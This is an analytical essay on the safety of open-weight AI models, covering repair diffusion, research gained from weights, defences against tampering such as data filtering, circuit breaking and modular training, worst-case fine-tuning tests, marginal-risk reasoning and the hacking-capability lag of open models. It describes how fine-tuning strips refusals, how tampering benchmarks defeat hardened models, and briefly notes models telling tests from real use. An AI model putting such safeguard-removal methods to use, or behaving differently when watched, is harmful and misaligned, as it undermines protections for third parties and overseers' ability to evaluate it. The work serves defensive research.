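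Once OpenSSL had published its repair, website operators had to install it. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly to see whether they did. Within 48 hours, every vulnerable site among the 500 most popular had installed the repair. Smaller sites were slower, and almost two months later 3 per cent of the encrypted sites among the top million were still exposed. So outdated copies are a problem for open-source software too, but operators updated most of the important ones within days.

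Software projects seem to change their AI models more slowly than their ordinary software libraries. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects that contain downloaded models, across 4,988 releases. Models changed in 406 of 2,814 comparisons between successive releases, about one in seven, while libraries changed three times as often. When developers did change the models, they mostly added new ones and kept the old. A project may have good reason to keep a model that works, and the study did not count how many of the old models had known safety flaws. Still, a developer who publishes a safer version of an open model can't expect many users to switch to it quickly.

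Even an easy fix can fail to reach many of the models that need it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines a small language model saved in a file format that can contain hidden code, which runs on the computer that opens the file. Saving the same weights in a safer format fixes this without retraining. The model was used in 82 applications on Hugging Face, and other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which had moved to the safer format.

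A company that hosts its model has a large advantage here. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one for every user at once. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which the company could not withdraw. But the advantage depends on the company's willingness to act. If OpenAI had decided that flattery was good for business, its users could not have repaired the model themselves, whereas users of an open model could at least have tried.

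These differences in speed stem from a difference in motive, which the letter's comparison leaves out. The operators of websites exposed to Heartbleed wanted it fixed because they were its potential victims. People running a model likewise want some flaws fixed, such as a backdoor, a tendency to invent facts or a weakness that lets strangers hijack a company's assistant. But when a model explains how to make a weapon, the harm falls on third parties. The user who asked for the explanation doesn't want the flaw fixed and can keep the old copy for good. Openness can therefore help much more with flaws that hurt the people running a model than with flaws that help them hurt others.

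Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, and the harm depends on how fast repairs spread. Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw before its disclosure, but attacks began within a day and eventually came from almost 700 sources. OpenSSL released the repair with the news, so attackers had little time to hit the largest sites. But a published way around an open model's safeguards will work on existing copies for as long as people keep them.

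### Safety research that needed the weights

The case for openness rests partly on repairing the released model, but researchers can also learn things from it that make later models safer, including closed ones. Three bodies of evidence from 2025 and 2026 bear on this.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, look for the internal activity behind a behaviour such as refusing a request. To test whether a pattern that accompanies refusals also causes them, they have to suppress or amplify it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about models from papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025, and records what share of the findings about each model rests on such interventions. The share is close to zero for closed models, while for open-weight models it varies widely but is generally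 higher. The catalogue is incomplete, since about 45 per cent of the 2025 papers yielded no clear finding, but one would expect this difference between closed and open-weight models when outsiders cannot access the inside of a closed model.

It is less clear that this work has made anyone's model safer. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that developers had so far made little use of interpretability in the systems they sell. Selected researchers could also have run many of the same experiments through structured access, if developers had let them use the company's machines. But to try an unpromising idea, they would have needed permission from a company that the results might embarrass.

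Replication is a stronger argument for openness. A safety finding deserves more trust once a second team has repeated it, which requires access to the same model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* examines papers that used closed models from the major providers. By June 2026, 14,723 of them (71.6 per cent) relied on at least one model that its provider had deprecated, or marked for retirement. In 7,067 papers (34.3 per cent), at least one model had already been shut down, so nobody outside the company can repeat that part of the work. Almost three times as many papers were affected by deprecation in mid-2026 as in late 2025. These figures cover research of all kinds, but there is no obvious reason why safety research would be exempt.

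Downloaded weights solve this problem completely for experiments on a finished model. They affect the models people use indirectly, by letting researchers replicate experiments and weed out false safety claims. A company could achieve most of this benefit without an open release by promising to keep retired models running for researchers. Keeping that promise would cost money, and researchers would have to trust the company to do so for many years.

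The best evidence that open weights have improved widely used models comes from safety tools. *Position* (2025), which argues for requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Llama and its derivatives to test defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), attack-testing methods, or interpretability tools. The Llama family also includes Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier that reads requests and answers and flags harmful ones. According to the paper, developers later used several of the tools in proprietary frontier models.

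The count comes from advocates of a policy it supports, and it does not show that closed developers would otherwise have lacked these tools. But it is plausible that open research finds its way into commercial use, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the first International AI Safety Report, also reports that proprietary developers often adopt techniques developed on open models. Structured access would have served dozens of scattered university groups poorly, because each would have had to apply to a company. It would make little sense for a safety classifier, which is published so that other companies can install it in their own systems. Yet none of this required anyone to publish the weights of a frontier model, because a classifier is a small model with a narrow task and most Llama models were modest enough for a university to run.

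### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter three days after it appeared, in a post that Anthropic published. He opposed banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signers about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. But he rejected the idea that open weights "necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and thought the opposite at least as likely. His reasons, given elsewhere in the post, were that it is very hard to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells closed models, though he denied that protecting the business was his aim.

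The word "necessarily" makes his task easier. The signers wrote only that openness "may be" an important path to safety and that safety "may depend" on it, and a single counterexample does not refute either claim. But claims this cautious give a government little help in deciding whether releasing a particular model is wise.

The best reply to Amodei is that an open model can help researchers develop safeguards even if those safeguards are harder to keep in place on the open model itself. His three reasons all concern keeping safeguards in place. They are good reasons to expect an open model to be less safe than the same model behind a company's filters, but they do not show that researchers learn less from it. Inventing a sturdier safeguard requires attacking it, altering the model around it and trying again many times, which is easier for researchers who have their own copy of the model.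 If closed developers then adopt the safeguard, the open model can make other models safer even if it is less safe itself.

This reply is a good defence of having some open models, but a weaker defence of releasing the most capable ones, which is what worries Amodei. If research on models of 25 billion weights produces most of the safety tools, publishing a model a hundred times larger adds danger without adding much research. The proposal in *Position* follows that logic. But some failures may appear only in highly capable models. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, and a small analog might be too weak to do so. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Outsiders can therefore learn something from large open models,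 but this doesn't settle whether they need their own copy or only deep access for a few months.

Casper and colleagues, including researchers at Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute, also noted in 2026 that there is still little research on safety tools designed for open-weight models. The signers expected a broad community to develop safeguards, and it has, but many of these safeguards work best on a company's own servers, where the user cannot switch them off.

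Amodei wanted to settle the dispute by "rigorous pre-release testing". Tests can show what a model is able to do and how easily its safeguards can be removed, but not what several thousand researchers would discover with it over the following two years. A regulator who relied on such tests alone would measure the risks of a release and omit the benefits.

### Measuring the net effect

Researchers could measure part of the benefit by planting known flaws in a model, such as a hidden trigger or a habit of concealing errors, and asking comparable teams to find them. Some teams would have only the chat window, some structured access on the developer's machines, and some the weights. If the teams with structured access found nearly as many flaws as those with the weights, the scrutiny argument would favour structured access over release. The experiment would need models of several sizes, because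 a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Other evidence would have to come from records, such as a public register of serious flaws found in open and closed models. For each flaw, it could list the dates of release and discovery, who found the flaw, what access they needed, and how long the repair took. The share of users still on the flawed version would be the hardest to record. Durumeric and colleagues could measure it for Heartbleed because web servers respond to anyone who contacts them, but privately run models do not. Three weeks after the Heartbleed disclosure, they also began warning the operators of exposed servers in two waves. They compared the operators they had warned with those they had not, and found that a warning raised the rate of repair by 47 per cent. Researchers could run the same trial with the maintainers of flawed open models, because derivatives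 on Hugging Face are visible.

The claim that open research improves closed models can also be checked. Developers describe their safeguards in system cards, and historians of the field could trace each safeguard back to the model on which its inventors first made it work, then record that model's size and who had access to it. If most safeguards came from small open models, governments would have reason to protect small releases, but little reason to count safety research as a benefit of releasing the largest models. If many came from open models near the frontier, the signers would have a much stronger case than the one they made.

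Calculating the net effect would mean subtracting the harm people do with open models after removing their safeguards. That harm is harder to count than flaws or repairs, because the people responsible work in private and one rare catastrophe could outweigh years of useful research.

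## Can safeguards survive in a model that anyone can change?

How much harm people can do with an open model depends on which safeguards still work once they have their own copy. Most safeguards on a hosted model depend on the company controlling the computers that run it, so the company loses them when it publishes the weights.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present, though clever prompts sometimes get past them | Present in the file, but removable |
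| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's servers, out of users' reach | Work only while the person running the model leaves them on |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of misuse | None by the developer |
| Identity checks and account bans | Possible | No accounts to check or ban |
| Updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who choose to install them |
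| Withdrawal | Possible | Impossible for existing copies |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Hold unless a user supplies the information | Hold unless someone supplies the information or trains the model on it |

Further training can remove a model's trained refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already made thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled. They expect that enough training on enough data will defeat any defence. A defence can only make safeguards harder or more expensive to remove, so its value depends on how much difficulty or expense it adds.

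### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights and teaches the model to withhold it. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents from the training data, so the model never learns the material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, or at the UK's AI Security Institute.

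Their filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90 per cent of the training documents had too few of these terms to need further review and were kept. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to discard. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

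The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. They tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. A model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

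The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning breaks some other safeguards, but fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

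In absolute terms, the barrier is modest. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a short attack could probably run a longer one. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power, because producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether this would stop many people. Filtering probably hinders an amateur far more than a state laboratory, which already has experts.

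Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and put each one to the models with and without a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject, kept untampered models from doing well even with the abstract. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

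A model that can search the web may therefore find much of the knowledge its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could have searched the web too, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single fact on a public page, but less so for a task that involves finding and combining many papers. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that lacks knowledge of biology may likewise search that field badly. However, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

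Filtering training data seems to work better for removing specialised knowledge than for shaping general conduct. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and some resist hostile prompts less well than models trained on unfiltered data. Hacking may be a hard case, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one.

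Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. As of October 2026, it was not yet known whether filtering lasts as well in such models as in language models.

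### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering training data doesn't help a developer whose model is already trained, so many researchers have looked for ways to alter a finished model that make it hard for later fine-tuning to restore what they suppressed. One method is circuit breaking, while others simulate attacks during training and adjust the model to withstand them.

The inventors of these defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

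Part of the gap comes from how researchers test. A safeguard's inventor who tries only one attack at one setting may miss a slightly different attack that works. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models of up to about 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. The study scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test. Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

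This is strong evidence against relying on hardened refusals, but weaker evidence about filtering. Hossain and colleagues measured whether a model would comply, and a filtered model may comply without knowing the answer.

Some researchers now try to build in resistance during the original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the discarded documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured resistance by how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring the model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, it took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. The advantage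 was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work better at larger sizes.

Even with the twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's original training, at roughly 20 training tokens per weight. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model also caught up after far less training than O'Brien and colleagues' models had withstood. The two teams used different subject areas, model sizes and measures, and a model can probably learn to predict the style of medical papers long before it can answer specialist questions. Still, the difference between their results is a reason not to quote any single figure as the strength of filtering.

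### Modular training

Filtering also has a commercial drawback. A company that removes virology from its training data has to train a second model if it wants to sell one that knows virology to a vaccine laboratory. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way around this. Most of the team worked at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the paper.

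A method called GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both its general weights and the virology module. The training program always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, each kept or deleted, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

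The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights, which had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering would have, and the removal held up about as well when the researchers fine-tuned the model on roughly half a million tokens of the missing material. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of a method that suppresses knowledge after training.

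GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be for most of the internet. After the team hid half the labels, the filtered model was as good at the subjects it was meant not to learn as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through its training. With GRAM the figure was 60 per cent, so a good deal of knowledge still leaked into the general weights.

A developer could delete the sensitive modules, release the rest of the model openly, and keep the full version for approved customers. That would weaken one of the commercial objections to filtering. Amodei mentioned the research in his July post as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

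GRAM is still a long way from use, though. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not applied it to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The largest test model had 5 billion weights, and nobody yet knows how well the separation would hold up when a developer trains the model to follow instructions. Removal was more effective in larger models only when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects. A very large model with its virology module deleted might therefore be better at virology than a small model trained on it.

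### Estimating the worst case before release

Since no safeguard is certain to survive, a developer needs to know what its model could do without safeguards. Testing the model as released can be badly misleading. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored zero on one of the company's biology tests because it refused to answer.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make a copy of the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers brought the model's refusal rate close to zero without harming its other abilities, then trained it further in biology and hacking.

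They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

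Training for hacking achieved little. The altered model scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model completed any of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. The altered model often failed for reasons unrelated to security, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers say their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

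The study also produced a discouraging result for data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction. Casper and colleagues infer that the effect of filtering may depend on how a developer does it. Halving the material on a subject is also much milder than trying to remove it, so the result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*.

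Thinking Machines Lab, a company that sells a fine-tuning service, made a similar assessment of Inkling, an open model with 975 billion weights that it released on 15 July 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test. The company tested the model in-house for dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, and checked how it responded to harmful requests in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Four outside organisations had early access, including FAR.AI, which tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research, which tested it for deception and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case abilities.

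In the company's own tests, Inkling performed much like other open models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what other open models already posed, and published the weights under a permissive licence.

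Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling, as released, scored 98.6 per cent for safety on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. All eight rival models in the table scored at least 98 per cent. Hossain and colleagues ran the same test on their tampered models, and none stayed safe, so a high score at release does not show that a model will stay safe once altered. The card also reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and advises businesses to add outside filters. Such filters make sense for a company running a public chatbot, but an attacker would not add them.

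OpenAI's approach was stricter in one respect, because it compared its model with a fixed danger level as well as with other open models. But a worst-case test finds only the worst that the testers managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and outsiders will have years to find better methods. As the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons, in testimony quoted by Zhang, such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI's researchers expected that even small open models might one day reach the High level, and a test like theirs could then give a developer clear grounds to keep the weights private.

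### Unsolved problems and weak incentives

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. Several concern filtering, including how to do it across many languages and whether a model can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. Another is how to stop a model from using harmful information it finds through a search tool, even after someone has tampered with the model. Researchers also lack an agreed set of attacks for testing open models, so a developer can test against a weak attack and report a reassuring result.

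A developer could publish most of a model but keep a few layers on its own servers, so that it can watch how people use the model before deciding on a full release. But sending data back and forth slows the model down, and nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Developers could also put a hidden mark in the weights to help investigators trace copies, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can erase many of these marks.

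Companies have reported little work on safeguards that survive changes to a model. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only OpenAI reported testing a tampered model, and none of the ten mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some organisations may have done such work without describing it.

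Computing power can't be the main obstacle to filtering training data, since O'Brien and colleagues needed so little of it. The risk of a mistake is more serious, because a developer may find out only after an expensive training run that a filter was too weak or too broad. Developers also get little reward for filtering, because customers can see that a model is worse at biology but gain little if it is harder for strangers to misuse. If one company filters its data and a rival does not, attackers can use the rival's model.

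Secrecy slows progress further. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies have the resources for this research but hide how they train their models because of competition and copyright risks. Most universities and non-profits can't afford to train large models repeatedly to compare filters. Casper and colleagues report that some major publishers of open weights also use legal terms or technical barriers that hinder good-faith testing of the safeguards in finished models.

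## How much risk does one more open release add?

If one company keeps a dangerous model private, attackers may use another company's. A developer can therefore argue that its release is only as dangerous as the extra harm it makes possible, which researchers call its marginal risk. The concept works well for comparing a new model with similar ones already in circulation, less well for a long series of releases, and worst for the first open model with a dangerous ability.

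### What marginal risk measures

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it, given the models, search engines and other tools that people already have:

marginal risk = E(harm | release, W) − E(harm | no release, W)

E is the expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability, and W stands for everything else available in the world.

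The risk that an open release adds depends on what attackers could already do without it. Suppose, for example, that 100 people want to write a computer virus, and 40 of them could succeed using a new open model with its refusals removed. If 38 could already succeed with an older open model, the release adds two successful attackers. If only five could succeed with other tools, it adds 35. The new model would get the same score on a test of virus-writing in both cases, so testing it alone cannot establish its marginal risk. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

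Zhang credits the approach to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, whose paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out six steps. An assessor first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how. The assessor then establishes how much of this harm happens without open models and how well existing defences work against it. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the harm, consider how easily people could defend against the addition, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For scam emails, the assessor would ask how many criminals already send, how many spam filters catch, and whether better-written emails would get past the filters. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier misuse studies against these steps and concluded that the research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

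### What assessments still leave out

Most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models. Zhang adds that such comparisons can mislead unless assessors use the same baseline, which is often hard to establish.

Assessors also tend not to specify who the attacker is. A model that explains standard laboratory methods gives almost no help to a state weapons programme but may help a novice a good deal. Two companies that imagine different attackers will estimate different marginal risks for the same model. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would settle this description before testing, much as medical researchers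 commit to a plan of analysis before a trial.

With open weights, however, unskilled attackers can use the work of skilled ones. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. An ordinary user may not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but can download a copy from which a professional team has already removed them. An assessor who tests only what a novice could do with the original model will therefore underestimate the risk the release adds.

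Marginal risk can also change after a release. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026), Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, says that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and act on its own. People can keep building better harnesses for years after a developer publishes the weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever they change a model's training, tools or release method, which helps with the next version but not with the version already released.

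### How small increases add up

Bengio and colleagues point out that the increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each increase looks acceptable. Assessing each release on its own, however carefully, can miss that rise.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly risk of a certain kind of disaster is 1 per cent, and each new open release raises it by 10 per cent of its current level. The first release brings the risk to 1.1 per cent, an increase of 0.1 percentage points, which a regulator might well accept. The second brings it to 1.21 per cent. After ten releases the yearly risk is 1% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 per cent. The ten releases together more than doubled the risk, though each added less than a quarter of a percentage point. If the releases came a year apart, the chance of at least one disaster over the ten years would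 be about 16 per cent, compared with just under 10 per cent had the yearly risk stayed at 1 per cent.

The problem comes from moving the baseline. Each assessor treats earlier releases as part of the existing world, so the estimate for a new release leaves out the risk they added. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, compared Inkling with the open models of the time, and the next developer can now include Inkling in its baseline.

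The regulator in the example could avoid this by measuring every release against the original 1 per cent. If it had set a limit of 1.5 per cent in advance, it would have accepted four releases and refused the fifth. But this requires estimating the total risk, which is harder than comparing two similar models. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend the looser approach of periodically reviewing whether the accumulated growth in capabilities calls for a different threshold.

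The strength of this objection depends on how the releases compare in ability. The risk from ten equally capable models would not compound as in the example, because an attacker who has one gains little from the other nine. The risk grows when each model can do somewhat more than the last, as successive open models generally can. Better defences could offset some of that growth, but comparing one release with the next would not show whether they had.

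### What rivals would release anyway

Supporters of open release reply that if a rival is going to publish a comparable model anyway, the baseline should include that model as well as those already available. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere once models are freely available. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States abandoned open models, Chinese ones would keep spreading and might be more dangerous than American models built with better safeguards.

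The reply is correct under the definition, because the harm without a release includes whatever other people would do. How far it justifies a release depends on how likely a rival is to publish and how soon. Suppose that publishing a model raises the yearly risk of a disaster by one percentage point. If a rival would certainly publish an equally capable model six months later, going first adds half a point in total. If the rival has only an even chance of ever publishing, going first adds that half point plus an expected half point in each year after the six months.

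Rivals don't publish every model, and they sometimes take precautions before publishing. Alibaba is one of the largest publishers of open weights, but the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models list its Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service. In August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners examined the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published the weights. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing that model. The Z.ai and Moonshot cases suggest that rivals will release capable models anyway, but somewhat later or in a weaker form than they could have.

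A rival's progress may also depend on the company deciding whether to release its model's weights. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may help explain the results of Moonshot's earlier K3. Hedlin proposes that leading closed developers sell American open-weight companies the right to distill their models, which implies that the outputs are valuable training material. Publishing the weights of a leading model would give rivals even more to build on. The rival's next release would then come sooner, so its timing cannot be treated as fixed when judging the decision to publish.

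The reply also fails when everyone uses it. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each can say that its own release adds no risk because the other four are about to publish. If all five publish, each can still claim to have added no risk, even though the world has gone from having no such open models to having five. One company acting alone may have no better option. But a government that can restrain all five, or several governments acting together, should compare the risk of all five releases with the risk of none. Stoica's argument is therefore strongest against restrictions by the United States alone, and much weaker against an agreement that includes China.

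### How far open models trail closed ones

The argument that one more release adds little risk when rivals have already released similar models is least convincing for the companies with the best models, because no open model matches theirs. If one of these companies published its best model, attackers would get its abilities months earlier. Several organisations have tried to measure how many months.

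In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest called for at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

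The other kind of test simulated a whole attack. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 computers and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than tasks, and because a model may stall from poor planning even when it knows enough about hacking to continue. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

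The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of GLM-5.2, judging it probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Later that July the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the gap between models as test results rather than as a lag in months. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, the best closed models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

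On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open models lagged by six to seven months in hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the gap had widened since July. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Epoch's estimate, so the lag may have changed since.

Epoch AI measures general ability by combining results from dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag is the time between closed models reaching a score and the latest open model matching it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months, or eight points, between January and late May 2026. Eight points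 is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of around three months, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier cited outside data for a gap of four to eight months.

These figures are less exact than they look. The margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap on Epoch's index, although Epoch's best estimates put them almost seven points apart. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. But private testers often use outside hosting companies for the open models, and poor hosting may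 make those models look worse than they are.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in danger between two models, because progress is uneven. In April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest jumps yet in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model six months behind the frontier is only a little less dangerous than the best closed model just before such a jump, but may be far less dangerous just after it. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps. Epoch's October figure suggests that GLM-5.3, released in August, had not, because a lag of six to seven months puts it level with the frontier early in the year, before those jumps.

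But open models have quickly matched earlier advances by closed models. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had solved any task in CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and the open model Kimi K3 did so by the summer, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

### What a lag of months buys

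AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can watch for misuse, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos for this purpose. Repairs made during those months still protect people after an open model catches up, so a delay can reduce harm permanently if defenders use it.

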